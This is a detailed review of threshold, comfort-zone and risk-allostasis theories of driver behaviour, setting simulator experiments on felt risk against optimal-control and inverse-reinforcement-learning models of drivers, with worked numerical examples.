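Fuller proposed a threshold model in 1984, long before his theory of task-difficulty homeostasis. In his threat avoidance theory, drivers learn which situations are dangerous and respond only when those situations come up. But most mistakes don't cause a crash, so a driver who follows too closely for years without one may never learn to connect that distance with danger. Learnt margins can therefore be much smaller than safe ones, and drivers would get no warning.

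### The multiple comfort zone model

Summala developed zero-risk theory into the multiple comfort zone model, which he set out in 2005 and 2007. He compared safety margins to personal space. People feel uneasy when a stranger stands too close, and drivers keep a similar space around their cars. The most important margins are times, such as time to collision and time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave its lane if the driver stopped correcting its course. The model also includes more mundane limits, such as seat comfort.

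Suppose a car is 0.6 m from the edge of its lane and drifting toward it at 0.2 m/s. The time to lane crossing is 3 s. If the lane is wider and the car is 1 m from the edge, the time is 5 s. A driver who wants to go faster can now do so, but at the same angle to the lane edge, a faster car drifts sideways faster, so the extra time shrinks. A driver who is already going as fast as she wants keeps the extra time.

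A driver who breaches none of her margins is in her comfort zone. She feels generally comfortable, perhaps mildly pleased, but she does not monitor this comfort or try to increase it. For example, a driver 3 s behind a truck might be very slightly more comfortable at 4 s. She would drop back if she were aiming for comfort, but in Summala's model she stays at 3 s because neither distance breaches a margin.

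Summala explicitly says that drivers satisfice, often without thinking about it. In his model, drivers are also uncomfortable when they make too little progress, so a driver stuck behind a tractor has a reason to act even though she is safe. The model therefore includes an aspiration level for progress as well as safety margins.

Fuller argued in 2011 that risk allostasis theory already covers motives and safety margins, because motives help to set the driver's target range and safety margins are part of how difficult driving seems. His theory has a lot in common with Summala's comfort zone model, since both predict that drivers will make driving easier when it feels too risky. But the comfort zone has no lower limit like that of Fuller's range. Summala allows that some people speed for pleasure, but he treats this as one motive among others, not as a correction that drivers make whenever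 driving gets too easy.

Lewis-Evans prefers Summala's model but finds it vague about what leads people to set their thresholds and why they sometimes ignore the warning. This vagueness exposes the model to the same charge of circularity as Wilde's theory. If a driver follows a truck at 1 s, one can say that the driver's margin is less than 1 s, or that a motive has overridden it. Neither statement explains the behavior unless there is some other way to measure the margin.

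### What drivers monitor

Several critics, including Fuller and Rothengatter, asked how the risk monitor could tell that risk was too high if drivers were not monitoring risk all the time. The answer is that drivers continuously monitor gaps, closing speeds and their position in the lane, which they have to do anyway to control the car. They feel risk only when what they perceive passes a threshold, just as a fuel warning light comes on only when the fuel drops below a limit, even though a float in the tank measures the level continuously.

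In 2011 Fuller argued that the things drivers avoid must keep their emotional charge, because neutral things could not prompt anyone to avoid them. Lewis-Evans replied that a brick wall, for example, becomes frightening when a driver is heading toward it at high speed. The driver does not keep track of every wall he could hit and feel a little afraid of each one.

Other critics doubted that anyone could learn enough margins to cover every situation. Lewis-Evans thinks these critics underestimate how predictable roads are and how many years people have spent moving around obstacles before they learn to drive. A general rule about how close things are to the car can also cover many obstacles.

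He also argues that constantly checking a feeling would waste energy, because the body usually reacts only when something goes out of bounds. This argument is less convincing, since a driver who constantly checks gaps and lane position uses energy too.

### Drivers in a hurry

If motives can override a margin, people should accept smaller margins when they are in a hurry. Bärgman, Smith and Werneke (2015), in *Quantifying drivers’ comfort-zone and dread-zone boundaries*, tested this with 22 drivers on a Swedish airfield. The drivers had to turn left at a junction as a full-sized balloon car approached at 50 km/h. The researchers varied the timing between runs, and on each run the driver decided whether to turn in front of the balloon car or wait for it to pass. The safety margin was the time between the driver's car leaving the area where the two paths crossed and the balloon car entering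 it.

Drivers first turned as they would on the way to work or the grocery store, and later as if they were very late for a job interview. In each condition, the researchers adjusted the gap in steps to find the smallest that the driver would take. The median margin was 2.26 s in the comfortable condition and 1.50 s in the hurried one. All 20 drivers with usable data accepted a smaller margin when hurried, typically about 70% of their comfortable margin. When hurried, drivers also generally cornered harder, and on average they rated the turns as riskier and less comfortable.

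Bärgman and colleagues infer that drivers have two boundaries. Drivers voluntarily cross the first, the comfort-zone boundary, only when they have an extra motive, such as being late. Even then, they never voluntarily cross the dread-zone boundary beyond it.

The experiment shows that margins are flexible, but it is weaker evidence for a second boundary. It tested only one level of hurry, created by an instruction, so it could reveal only one smaller margin. Someone driving an injured child to hospital might accept an even smaller one, such as 1.2 s. Drivers whose questionnaire answers suggested they were more rule-following accepted smaller margins when hurried. The researchers suggest that these drivers may have been more willing to push themselves when instructed to, in which case the size of the drop partly reflects obedience. The hurried runs also always came last, after drivers had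 become used to the balloon car.

The result is also compatible with optimising, since a driver who is late gives more weight to lost time and so will accept a smaller gap, even without a boundary.

### Felt risk at different speeds

A more direct test is to ask drivers how much risk they feel. In its simplest form, a threshold model makes felt risk depend on the safety margin $m$ as follows:

$$\text{felt risk} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m \ge m_0 \\ k\,(m_0 - m) & \text{if } m < m_0 \end{cases}$$

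Here $m_0$ is the smallest margin that causes no discomfort, and $k$ is how quickly discomfort grows as the margin falls below $m_0$. If $m_0$ is a headway of 2 s, a driver feels the same at 3 s and at 4 s. Under a target theory, these two headways must feel different, or the driver could not tell which was closer to her target.

Fuller, McHugh and Pender (2008) showed people videos of a residential road, a rural road and a dual carriageway. They digitally altered the speed of the footage and played each road at its slowest speed first, then 5 mph faster each time. After each clip, people rated how difficult it would be to drive at that speed and how much risk they would feel. They also estimated how often they would crash or lose control.

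Fuller and his colleagues expected difficulty to rise steadily with speed and felt risk to appear only past a threshold, but both rose steadily. Only the estimates of crashes showed a threshold. A straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in felt risk (r² = .98). This figure probably describes averages, because individual people's ratings rarely fit a line that closely. Kinnear, Stradling and McVey found similar straight lines for difficulty and felt risk in the same year. These results are the main experimental support for risk allostasis theory.

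Lewis-Evans and Rothengatter (2009) suspected that the ascending order had encouraged people to rate each clip slightly higher than the one before. They put 47 students in a driving simulator with the speedometer covered and presented nine speeds in random order, from 20 to 100 km/h on a residential road and from 80 to 160 km/h on a dual carriageway. The simulator controlled the speed. In one task the students steered, and in another they only watched. They rated the risk they felt on a scale from 1 ("no risk") to 7.

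When students steered on the residential road, felt risk did not change with speed from 20 to 40 km/h (r² = .00) but rose with speed from 50 km/h upward (r² = .51). On the dual carriageway, it was flat up to 100 km/h and rose from 110 km/h. In the flat ranges, the average rating was between 1 and 2, so many of the students felt no risk.

The students also drove each road once at a speed of their choice, which averaged 58 km/h on the residential road and 117 km/h on the dual carriageway. The researchers lined up each student's ratings around their chosen speed. Rated difficulty was flat at the slower speeds and rose at the faster ones, so the students tended to drive about as fast as they could before it started to feel harder. It is hard to explain with a target theory why someone would choose 58 km/h over 40 km/h if the two feel the same, whereas in a threshold model the driver chooses the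 higher speed to arrive sooner.

It is still unclear why the two experiments disagree. Fuller told Lewis-Evans that he had tried other orders and found the same straight lines, and another study had found that order made little difference. The simulator had sound and a wide field of view, while the videos showed real, more complicated roads. Steering does not seem to be the reason, because ratings followed much the same pattern when the students only watched.

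### Felt risk at different following distances

Drivers control headway as well as speed, so Lewis-Evans, de Waard and Brookhuis (2010) had 40 people follow a car at 50 km/h in the simulator, at eight headways from 4.0 s down to 0.5 s. The simulator kept the headway fixed while participants steered. Ratings of risk, difficulty, effort and discomfort barely changed between 4.0 and 2.5 s, but were higher at headways of 2.0 s and below.

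Participants also chose their own headway, after being told to follow as closely as they could while still feeling comfortable. They averaged 1.78 s when driving on the right and 1.67 s when driving on the left, which was unfamiliar to people used to Dutch roads. Both averages are close to the headway at which the ratings began to rise, but participants had practically been asked to find their limit.

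The thresholds did not differ between new and experienced drivers, although one might expect them to if they come from experience. Some participants had driven only 300 km in their lives and others 350,000 km. Driving on the unfamiliar side of the road also made little difference. Lewis-Evans suggests that people learn these thresholds very early, which is possible, but the experiment did not test this on complete beginners.

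The results fit less well around each person's chosen headway. Felt risk and discomfort still rose at shorter headways, but difficulty and effort stayed flat, apart from a peak at the chosen headway. The peak is easy to explain, because people had to control their own speed only in that condition. Lewis-Evans attributes the flatness to missing data. Many people chose headways so short that there were not three shorter ones to compare, and the researchers filled the gaps with averages from the same person's other ratings. This would flatten a trend, but felt risk rose even though its gaps were filled the same way.

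Another possibility is that following closely was not much harder. The simulator kept the distance, so participants only had to steer, whether they followed at 0.5 s or 4.0 s. If so, people can tell risk and difficulty apart when the two differ, which would weaken Fuller's idea that one is practically a measure of the other.

People who chose shorter headways also reported more risk while following at them (r = −.43 to −.49), which fits zero-risk theory poorly. If everyone had stopped closing the gap at their own threshold, those who followed closely should have felt no more risk than those who followed from farther back. The instruction to get as close as possible may have led some drivers to go past their thresholds.

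In *The influence of time headway on subjective driver states*, Siebert, Oehl and Pfister (2014) repeated the experiment in another simulator with 33 students, at 50, 100 and 150 km/h. At all three speeds, ratings hardly changed between 4.0 and 2.5 s and rose clearly at 2.0 s and below. At 4.0 s, 21 of the 33 students reported no risk at 50 km/h, 24 at 100 km/h and 18 at 150 km/h. Most students' ratings therefore fit zero-risk theory, but a sizeable minority reported some risk even at 4.0 s.

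### Adding mental arithmetic

The 2010 experiment and the earlier one set the same speeds or headways for everyone. In a third experiment, Lewis-Evans, de Waard and Brookhuis (2011) based the test speeds on each person's own preferred speed. They analysed data from 53 students, who first drove a winding rural road in the simulator at whatever speed felt most comfortable. The simulator then made the car 10, 20 or 30 km/h faster or slower, or left its speed unchanged, and handed control back. The student had to hold that speed for a minute without a speedometer.

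On the same seven-point scale, average felt risk at or below the preferred speed stayed within 0.4 points of its level when the student drove freely. At 10 to 30 km/h above the preferred speed, felt risk was 1.4 to 2.9 points higher than in free driving. The change is sharp, but people who have just watched the simulator speed up their car may think they should report more risk.

Students also did each drive with a second task, in which they heard a digit every 1.8 s, added it to the one before and said the answer aloud. The researchers expected this extra load either to remove the threshold or to lower the speed at which it appeared, but it did neither. The task increased difficulty and effort at every speed, but both still stayed flat below the preferred speed and rose with speed above it.

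The arithmetic also raised felt risk by more than a point at the slower speeds, where the students were presumably well within their usual margins. Strictly, the subjective risk monitor should not have responded there. Lewis-Evans argues that the second task produced feelings of its own, on top of those from breaching a margin. If that is right, felt risk does not come only from margins on the road.

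Under Fuller's theory, a driver who finds the task harder should slow down. But doing arithmetic made students speed up when they were trying to drive 20 or 30 km/h below their preferred speed, and slow down when they were trying to drive 30 km/h above it. In both cases they drifted back toward their usual speed. Recarte and Nunes (2002) had similarly found that mental load made drivers speed up when they were going more slowly than they would have liked, whether or not they could see a speedometer.

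Lewis-Evans takes this as evidence that drivers control speed largely by habit. The ratings support him, because drivers rated speeds above and below their preferred speed as less typical, even where their ratings of risk and difficulty stayed flat. Drivers may therefore have something like a target for speed without having one for risk. However, the researchers had told the students to hold a set speed, so the drift shows what happens when attention lapses, not how fast distracted drivers would choose to go.

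### How sharp the threshold is

The table gives r² for felt risk in the safer and the more dangerous part of each simulator experiment, for conditions in which people steered.

| Experiment | Safer part | r² | More dangerous part | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential road (2009) | 20 to 40 km/h | .00 | 50 km/h and above | .51 |
| Dual carriageway (2009) | 80 to 100 km/h | .00 | 110 to 160 km/h | .34 |
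| Following on the right (2010) | 4.0 to 2.5 s | .03 | 2.0 to 0.5 s | .33 |
| Following on the left (2010) | 4.0 to 2.5 s | .02 | 2.0 to 0.5 s | .26 |
| Preferred speed, no arithmetic (2011) | 30 to 10 km/h below | .07 | 0 to 30 km/h above | .26 |
| Preferred speed, with arithmetic (2011) | 30 to 10 km/h below | .04 | 0 to 30 km/h above | .15 |
| Siebert and colleagues, 50 km/h | 4.0 to 2.5 s | .01 | 2.0 to 0.5 s | .52 |
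| Siebert and colleagues, 100 km/h | 4.0 to 2.5 s | .01 | 2.0 to 0.5 s | .51 |
| Siebert and colleagues, 150 km/h | 4.0 to 2.5 s | .05 | 2.0 to 0.5 s | .37 |

A narrow range lowers r² by itself, because it leaves less variation for a line to explain. On the residential road, the safer part covers only three speeds and the rest covers six. If felt risk had risen at the same rate throughout, with the same scatter, r² for the three slow speeds would have been about .2. It was actually .00, so the narrow range can't explain the whole difference between the two parts. The headway experiments don't have this problem, because both parts cover four headways.

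Felt risk rose slightly in the safer part of several experiments. The rise is statistically significant for following on the right, for both conditions of the 2011 experiment, and for Siebert's students at 150 km/h. It also appears on the residential road when the researchers align ratings around each person's chosen speed (r² = .07). Difficulty did not rise in the safer part in any of these cases. This pattern fits poorly with threshold models, in which felt risk, specifically, should be absent until the driver breaches a margin.

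Lewis-Evans suspects that asking people to rate risk makes them think about it more than they would on an ordinary drive. Averages could also rise gradually even if every individual had a sharp threshold, because thresholds may differ between people. If most participants have a threshold of 2 s and a few have one of 3 s, the few will start to feel risk earlier and raise the average.

Conversely, a smooth curve can look like a threshold. Suppose felt risk is inversely proportional to headway, as task saturation is in Kashifi's model, and equals 1 at a headway of 1 s. As headway falls from 4.0 to 2.5 s, felt risk rises from 0.25 to 0.40, which would look flat on a seven-point scale. As headway falls from 2.0 to 0.5 s, it rises from 0.5 to 2.0, ten times as much. The headway experiments therefore rule out a straight line, but they don't show whether there is a real threshold or just a curve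 that gets steeper.

Summala and colleagues (2012) measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, as people drove through narrow gaps. According to Bärgman and colleagues, the response approximately followed a power function of the safety margin. A power function has no threshold at which the response starts, although the response can be very small when the margin is large. Even if the body responds this way, drivers might not notice or act on the response until it is strong enough.

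The difference between a very small response and none may hardly matter to a driver in traffic. It matters more to an engineer, because a controller with a true threshold avoids the constant small corrections made by one that responds weakly to every change in the gap.

### What ratings can show

The rating scales may have hidden small changes. People who felt a very slight increase in risk could not choose a rating between 1 and 2, and nobody could choose one below 1. Ratings of risk, difficulty and effort correlated strongly in most of these experiments, and Summala has suggested that people confuse the terms when they stop to analyse them. Lewis-Evans thinks all three may be labels for much the same feeling.

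A simulator also removes the danger, yet participants reported considerable risk when it held them at a headway of 0.5 s. Lewis-Evans takes this as a sign that they were responding to learnt thresholds. They could equally have been reporting what they knew about tailgating. In that case, their ratings show which distances people consider dangerous, but not necessarily what they feel while driving.

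In 2011 Fuller made his theory harder to test with ratings by writing that feelings of risk guide drivers even though they may be "below the level of conscious awareness" much of the time. If so, a rating of "no risk" isn't evidence against the theory. But his own evidence came from people rating how much risk they felt, and he can't easily rely on those ratings while dismissing the later ones.

Lewis-Evans and three colleagues (2012) tested whether emotion can affect driving without awareness. They showed drivers in a simulator unpleasant pictures, hidden between neutral ones so that the drivers would not consciously notice them. People normally speed up on a second drive as they get used to the road. Drivers sped up less when the second drive included the unpleasant pictures, although their ratings of risk hardly changed. The effect appeared mainly in women, who made up most of the sample.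 Both kinds of theory can explain the result, since the pictures could have raised a level of risk that drivers were monitoring or pushed drivers past a threshold.

Physiological measurements on real roads are also hard to interpret. Taylor (1964) found that drivers' skin response peaked at places with many accidents, which Wilde and others took as a sign that drivers constantly monitor risk. Summala pointed out that many of these places also required a lot of steering, and physical effort can cause the same response. Fuller thought the peaks could just as well reflect how difficult it was to drive there.

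### What drivers did with a large gap

A separate part of Siebert's experiment tested whether the students would close a gap that was larger than necessary, which is better evidence than their ratings. They started 4.0 s behind another car in the simulator, were given control after ten seconds and were asked to keep the distance they would keep in real life. Over the last 30 seconds of a two-minute drive, their headways averaged 3.06 s at 50 km/h, 2.96 s at 100 km/h and 3.97 s at 150 km/h.

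All three averages are well above the 2.0 s at which ratings began to rise. That makes sense if drivers are indifferent to extra distance, because the students had nothing to gain by following more closely. They could not overtake, and the drive lasted two minutes however they drove. At 150 km/h, the average headway stayed almost exactly at the value the simulator had set at the start.

At the two lower speeds, however, the students closed the gap by about a second on average. A driver with a threshold rule would do this only if she wanted to go faster than the car ahead, and she would then probably keep closing until she reached her limit. Stopping the approach at 3 s looks more like a preferred gap. However, the average may combine people who stayed near 4 s with people who closed to about 2 s. A more informative test, which none of these experiments ran, would let the car in front pull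 away slightly while the follower is already travelling at exactly the speed she wants.

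## Optimal-control models of driving compared with thresholds

Engineers who study how cars handle need a model of the driver, because a car's path depends on how it is steered as well as on its tyres. Most have been more interested in what a good controller would do than in what drivers feel. In their optimal-control models, the driver minimises an objective function that usually gives her a reason to correct even tiny errors.

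### Planning a few seconds ahead

The model needs a description of how the car responds to the wheel and pedals, a preview of the road ahead, and a cost. The driver predicts where each possible series of actions would take the car over a set period, called the horizon. She then chooses the series that minimises

$$J = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} c(x_{i+1}, u_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the state of the car and the traffic at step $i$, $u_i$ is her action, $f$ describes how the state changes, and $c$ is the cost of one step. She carries out only the first action, looks at the road again a fraction of a second later, and repeats the whole calculation. Engineers call this model predictive control. Discarding most of each plan lets the driver correct for anything she failed to predict, such as a gust of wind.

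Charles MacAdam, an engineer at the University of Michigan, published the classic steering model of this kind in 1980 and 1981. His driver looks at the stretch of road that the car will cover in a preview time $T$. She chooses the steering angle that, if she held it for all of that time, would minimise the average squared distance between the car's path and the desired path. Let $e(\tau)$ be how far to the left of the car the desired path will be in $\tau$ seconds if she doesn't steer, and $g(\tau)$ how far left one unit of steering would move the car by then. The best steering angle is

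$$u = \frac{\int_0^T e(\tau)\,g(\tau)\,d\tau}{\int_0^T g(\tau)^2\,d\tau}.$$

MacAdam also included a delay for the driver's reaction time. He compared the model with measurements of real driving on a straight road and during lane changes.

Suppose the car is travelling parallel to the desired path but 0.5 m to its right, and for simplicity let $u$ be the car's sideways acceleration, so that $g(\tau) = \tau^2/2$. With a preview of one second, the formula gives 1.67 m/s² to the left, which passengers would notice. With two seconds it gives 0.42 m/s², so looking further ahead makes the steering gentler. If the car is only 1 cm off the path, the driver still steers, but a fiftieth as hard. A driver in Summala's comfort zone model would ignore both errors if she had plenty of room in her lane.

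People may not steer continuously. *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* (2017) models steering as separate adjustments that the driver makes when the car isn't where she expected it to be. A driver who steers this way can still be aiming for the middle of the lane, so separate adjustments alone don't show that she is indifferent to her position within it, even though they can look like threshold behaviour.

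### Targets inside the cost

MacAdam's driver is an optimiser with a target, because the cost is lowest on one particular line. Many later models also build a target into the cost. Ozkan and Ma (2022), in *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*, model a driver who follows another car and plans two to four seconds ahead. In steady traffic, the cost includes the squared difference between the actual gap and a desired gap, which is 5 m plus the distance the car covers in a desired headway. At 20 m/s with a desired headway of 1.5 s, the desired gap is 35 m, and a gap of 45 m adds as much to the cost as one of 25 m. This driver will shorten a gap that is larger than necessary, as a driver with a set-point rule would.

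Ozkan and Ma set the desired headway to the shortest headway the driver had shown in the data. Their model therefore uses as its target a value that a threshold theorist would probably call the driver's limit. The model also has separate limits, including a minimum gap of 5 m, but these matter mainly when traffic has almost stopped.

*Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields* (Jensen, Luster and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar cost function. The modelled driver weighs the risk at a single future moment against the effort of steering, braking or accelerating. Risk rises with the squared distance from the centre of the lane, the squared difference from a target speed, and closeness to obstacles. Jensen and colleagues contrast this model with a controller by Kolekar and colleagues that only keeps perceived risk below a threshold.

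The model was fitted to data from six students, who drove a 4.8 km course in a simulator with one hand and avoided four tyres lying in the road. It could predict a car's position 20 seconds ahead to within a few metres. However, the students were told to stay in their lane at about 45 mph, and there was no other traffic. Almost any sensible rule would have kept them near the same line at the same speed, so the accurate position predictions are weak evidence that they were minimising risk. Changes of speed would have been more informative, but the model predicted their timing poorly.

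### Recovering the cost from driving data

Instead of guessing the cost, researchers can estimate it from how people drive. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. (A reward is a cost with the sign reversed.)

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for 100 drivers whom cameras had recorded on US Highway 101 one morning. For each five-second scene, they generated about 30 paths that the driver could have taken, with different final speeds and lanes. They also simulated how the cars behind would brake in response. The reward for a path, $R$, is a weighted sum of its features, which include speed, acceleration, closeness to the cars in front and behind, and how much braking it forces on others. The model assumes that a driver takes path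 $j$ with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{R_j}}{\sum_i e^{R_i}},$$

so a path whose reward is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the paths that people actually took are as probable as possible.

The researchers then measured the distance between the predicted and real positions after five seconds, in scenes they had not used for fitting.

| Model | Average error (m) |
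|---|---|
| Separate weights for each driver | 2.07 |
| One set of weights for all drivers | 2.68 |
| Standard car-following and lane-changing rules | 4.50 |
| Constant speed | 4.99 |

The comparison favors the learned rewards because Huang and colleagues scored them on the best of their three most probable paths, but scored the other models on a single path. The personal weights had another advantage, since each driver's test scenes contained some of the same moments as the scenes used to fit the weights. Each car was filmed for only 50 to 70 seconds, and the researchers cut this into 50 five-second scenes, so the scenes must overlap.

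Leaving out the braking forced on other cars raised the error from 2.68 to 3.41 m with shared weights, but only from 2.07 to 2.20 m with personal weights. This suggests that drivers take some account of how much they make others brake, which a reward for speed alone would not include.

The study assumes that drivers maximise a reward and does not test this. The reward is linear in speed, so going from 100 to 110 km/h is worth as much as going from 50 to 60 km/h, and the model cannot represent a driver who values speed only until she reaches the speed she wants. Such a driver would also be hard to detect on a busy freeway at eight in the morning, when few people can go as fast as they would like. A good fit alone is weak evidence that drivers maximise a reward, because a model can copy people's actions without using one. Behaviour cloning, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation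 of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes as the simplest and most common way of learning from demonstrations, does this.

Single driving decisions can be hard to predict. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) estimated rewards for cutting in front of another car on German motorways. The most accurate model was right 76.4% of the time. Drivers stayed in their lane in 78.5% of cases, so always predicting "stay" would have been slightly more accurate. Song points out that the models were designed to accept false alarms to catch some cut-ins, which is reasonable. But the model that caught the most cut-ins missed 51% of them, and 58% of the cut-ins it predicted did not happen.

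Song also infers drivers' priorities from the weights, such as a weight of 2.000 on safety when cutting in, and 2.000 on both comfort and efficiency when staying in lane. The fitting procedure did not allow weights above 2, so these values show that the algorithm reached its upper limit and provide little evidence of how much drivers care about safety, comfort or efficiency.

A deeper problem is that more than one reward can explain the same driving. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls inverse reinforcement learning "inherently ill-posed" for this reason. A steady 2 s gap behind a truck fits both a reward that peaks at 2 s and one that is flat beyond 2 s, and more data from the same drive would not show which is right.

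One experiment is evidence against the simplest kind of maximising. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people online whether they would accelerate or stop at a yellow light. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning a rental car late. Most people chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating had the better expected outcome. Random errors cannot explain this, because in a model like that of Huang and colleagues, where better options are more probable, people never choose the worse of two options more than half the time.

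Kwon and colleagues explain the choice with prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and may dislike losses more than they like equal gains. The driver in that theory still maximises expected reward, but in a distorted form. A limit on the acceptable chance of a ticket would also explain why people stopped. Since nobody was really driving or paying fines, the experiment can't show which explanation holds on the road.

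### A safer car and three drivers

A made-up example shows how much the control rule can matter. Let the risk of driving at speed $v$, in km/h, be

$$\text{risk} = k\left(\frac{v}{100}\right)^4,$$

with $k = 1$ at first. Three drivers are travelling at 100 km/h, so each has a risk of 1. The target driver holds risk at 1. The threshold driver wants to travel at 100 km/h and accepts any risk up to 1. The maximising driver chooses the speed that gives the highest value of

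$$4\left(\frac{v}{100}\right) - k\left(\frac{v}{100}\right)^4,$$

where the first term is the benefit of speed.

All three now get a safer car, which halves $k$ and would cut everyone's risk to 0.5 if nobody changed speed. The target driver speeds up until $(v/100)^4 = 2$, at about 119 km/h, and her risk returns to 1. The threshold driver stays at 100 km/h because she is already going as fast as she wants. The maximising driver speeds up until a little more speed would add as much risk as benefit. This happens when $4 = 4k(v/100)^3$, at about 126 km/h, where her risk is 1.26. She takes more risk than before because, at any given speed, each extra km/h now adds half as much risk.

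The threshold driver looks safer than the target driver only because of the speed she wants. If she wanted to drive at 130 km/h, her threshold would have kept her to 100 km/h in the old car, and in the safer car she would speed up to 119 km/h, just as the target driver does.

| Driver | Speed in the safer car | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Holds risk at 1 | 119 km/h | 1.00 |
| Wants 100 km/h, accepts risk up to 1 | 100 km/h | 0.50 |
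| Wants 130 km/h, accepts risk up to 1 | 119 km/h | 1.00 |
| Maximises benefit minus risk | 126 km/h | 1.26 |

A threshold therefore restrains a driver only if she also has a modest aspiration level. Otherwise, she uses every safety improvement to drive faster until she reaches the speed she wants. In this example, the driver who wants 130 km/h reaches it once $k$ falls to about 0.35, and only further improvements make her safer.

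### How far the result depends on the curve

The order of the drivers in the table does not always hold. If risk rises with the eighth power of speed instead of the fourth, and the benefit is $8(v/100)$ so that everyone still starts at 100 km/h, the target driver speeds up to 109 km/h and the maximising driver to 110 km/h, so the choice between these two rules hardly matters when the curve is this steep. If risk rises only with the square of speed and the benefit is $2(v/100)$, they speed up to 141 and 200 km/h, respectively.

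The shape of the benefit matters even more. Suppose the maximising driver has to cover 100 km and wants to minimise the total cost of the trip. Each hour on the road costs her 3 units of lost time, plus the risk for that hour. The trip takes $100/v$ hours, so she minimises

$$\frac{100}{v}\left[3 + k\left(\frac{v}{100}\right)^4\right].$$

The driver who maximises travels at 100 km/h in the old car and 119 km/h in the safer one, and her risk per hour returns to exactly 1. She has no target level of risk, but after the change of car she is indistinguishable from the driver who has one. Even complete risk compensation can therefore come from maximising.

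A maximising driver can also behave like the threshold driver. Suppose the benefit of speed reaches 4 at 100 km/h and stays at 4 for any higher speed. When $k$ halves, she stays at 100 km/h and her risk falls to 0.5. Although she maximises, she does not speed up, because going faster would bring her no extra benefit.

The two drivers would choose different speeds if the road became more dangerous. If $k$ doubles from 1 to 2, the threshold driver slows to 84 km/h, which brings her risk back to 1. The maximising driver with the capped benefit slows to 79 km/h and has a risk of 0.79, because she keeps slowing down for as long as the risk she avoids is worth more than the speed she loses. The exact speeds depend on the invented curves, but with any curves a limit fixes how much risk is acceptable, while a maximiser's risk depends on how much benefit she would lose by reducing it.

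### When good enough is optimal

Defenders of optimisation have a good reply to the evidence for thresholds. Seeing, thinking and moving all take effort, and people see imperfectly. In a model that includes these limits, the optimal behaviour may look a lot like satisficing. For example, a driver who ignores a small change in the gap may be attending to something more important.

Cognitive scientists call one version of this idea resource rationality, which Ozkan and Ma describe as maximising utility with limited cognitive resources. Their model represents the limit as how far ahead a driver plans. They fitted it to one person, who drove nine simulated scenarios 30 times each, and found that the best-fitting horizon varied among 2, 3 and 4 seconds. They took this as a sign that mental resources change over time, which may be right, but the best value of almost any adjustable parameter will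 vary from scene to scene. The model's typical speed error was 1.28 m/s, and they did not report the error with a fixed horizon for comparison.

Computational rationality is a closely related approach that models behaviour as the best available to someone with human eyes, muscles and memory. Wang (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to people crossing the road. Simulated pedestrians with noisy vision learned by reinforcement learning when to cross in front of approaching cars. A pedestrian with perfect vision needs to know only how many seconds away the car is, but real people's decisions also depend on the car's speed, and the model with noisy vision reproduced this. Without the noise, pedestrians given an aversion to fast-approaching cars accepted the same gaps as those in the basic model. In a later study, Wang trained simulated pedestrians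 and drivers together, and they learned to yield and change speed smoothly in ways similar to recordings of real traffic.

An optimal-control model can also produce an actual threshold. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) describes an earlier model by Jokinen and colleagues of a driver who is also using a screen. The longer she looks away, the less certain she is of where the car is, until it becomes best to look back at the road. Suppose that the danger of another moment's inattention grows in proportion to both her speed and how long she has looked away. If it is best to look back after 2 s at 50 km/h, it is best to do so after 1 s at 100 km/h. The limit on how long she looks away would therefore seem fixed to someone who watched her at only one speed, even though it changes with speed.

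Whether a modelled driver ignores small errors depends on the form of the penalty for effort. Suppose the car is $e$ metres from where she would like it, and she moves it back by $u$ metres. If the penalty is $u^2$, she minimises $(e-u)^2 + u^2$ and corrects half of every error, however small. If the penalty is $0.4|u|$ instead, she ignores errors below 0.2 m and corrects a 0.5 m error by 0.3 m, leaving the car 0.2 m off. This is the rule for a target range in Fuller's theory, in which the driver corrects only as far as the nearest edge.

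However, the range has both a lower and an upper limit. Effort explains why a driver ignores a gap that is slightly too large, but not why she ignores one that is far too large. Explaining that requires assuming that extra distance carries no penalty, as threshold models already do. Optimisation with effort therefore works better as a defence of Fuller's theory than as a replacement for Summala's.

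Resource rationality also risks being able to explain any result, because if a modeller can choose the cost function, the noise and the planning horizon after seeing the data, almost any behaviour will be optimal for some combination of them. Critics found the same circularity in Wilde's target risk. Wang fitted the amount of visual noise to the crossing data, and measuring each person's eyesight separately would be a harder test of the model.

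The terms for the two kinds of model have also become blurred. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) says that drivers "satisfice under noise and time pressure", but its examples include models that weigh risks against rewards. A driver who tries to find the best option and makes mistakes isn't satisficing in Simon's sense.

The two approaches may still describe the same driver at different levels. Drivers could use a simple limit from moment to moment, without necessarily calculating anything, while years of practice have moved that limit to roughly the optimal value. Optimal control would then explain where thresholds come from, which Lewis-Evans found missing from Summala's model.

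### Flat costs and thresholds

A maximising driver would leave a needlessly large gap alone, just like a driver with a 2 s threshold, if she incurred no safety penalty at headways above 2 s and gained nothing from exceeding her desired speed. Observing how drivers respond to a large gap can therefore only rule out a target headway, or a safety penalty that keeps falling noticeably as the gap grows.

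Even that is difficult in practice. Huang and colleagues made the risk from the car in front equal to $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the headway in seconds. This curve is never flat, but it rises by only 0.06 as headway falls from 4.0 to 2.5 s, compared with 0.47 from 2.0 to 0.5 s. As in the headway experiments, the gentle part would be easy to mistake for a flat one.

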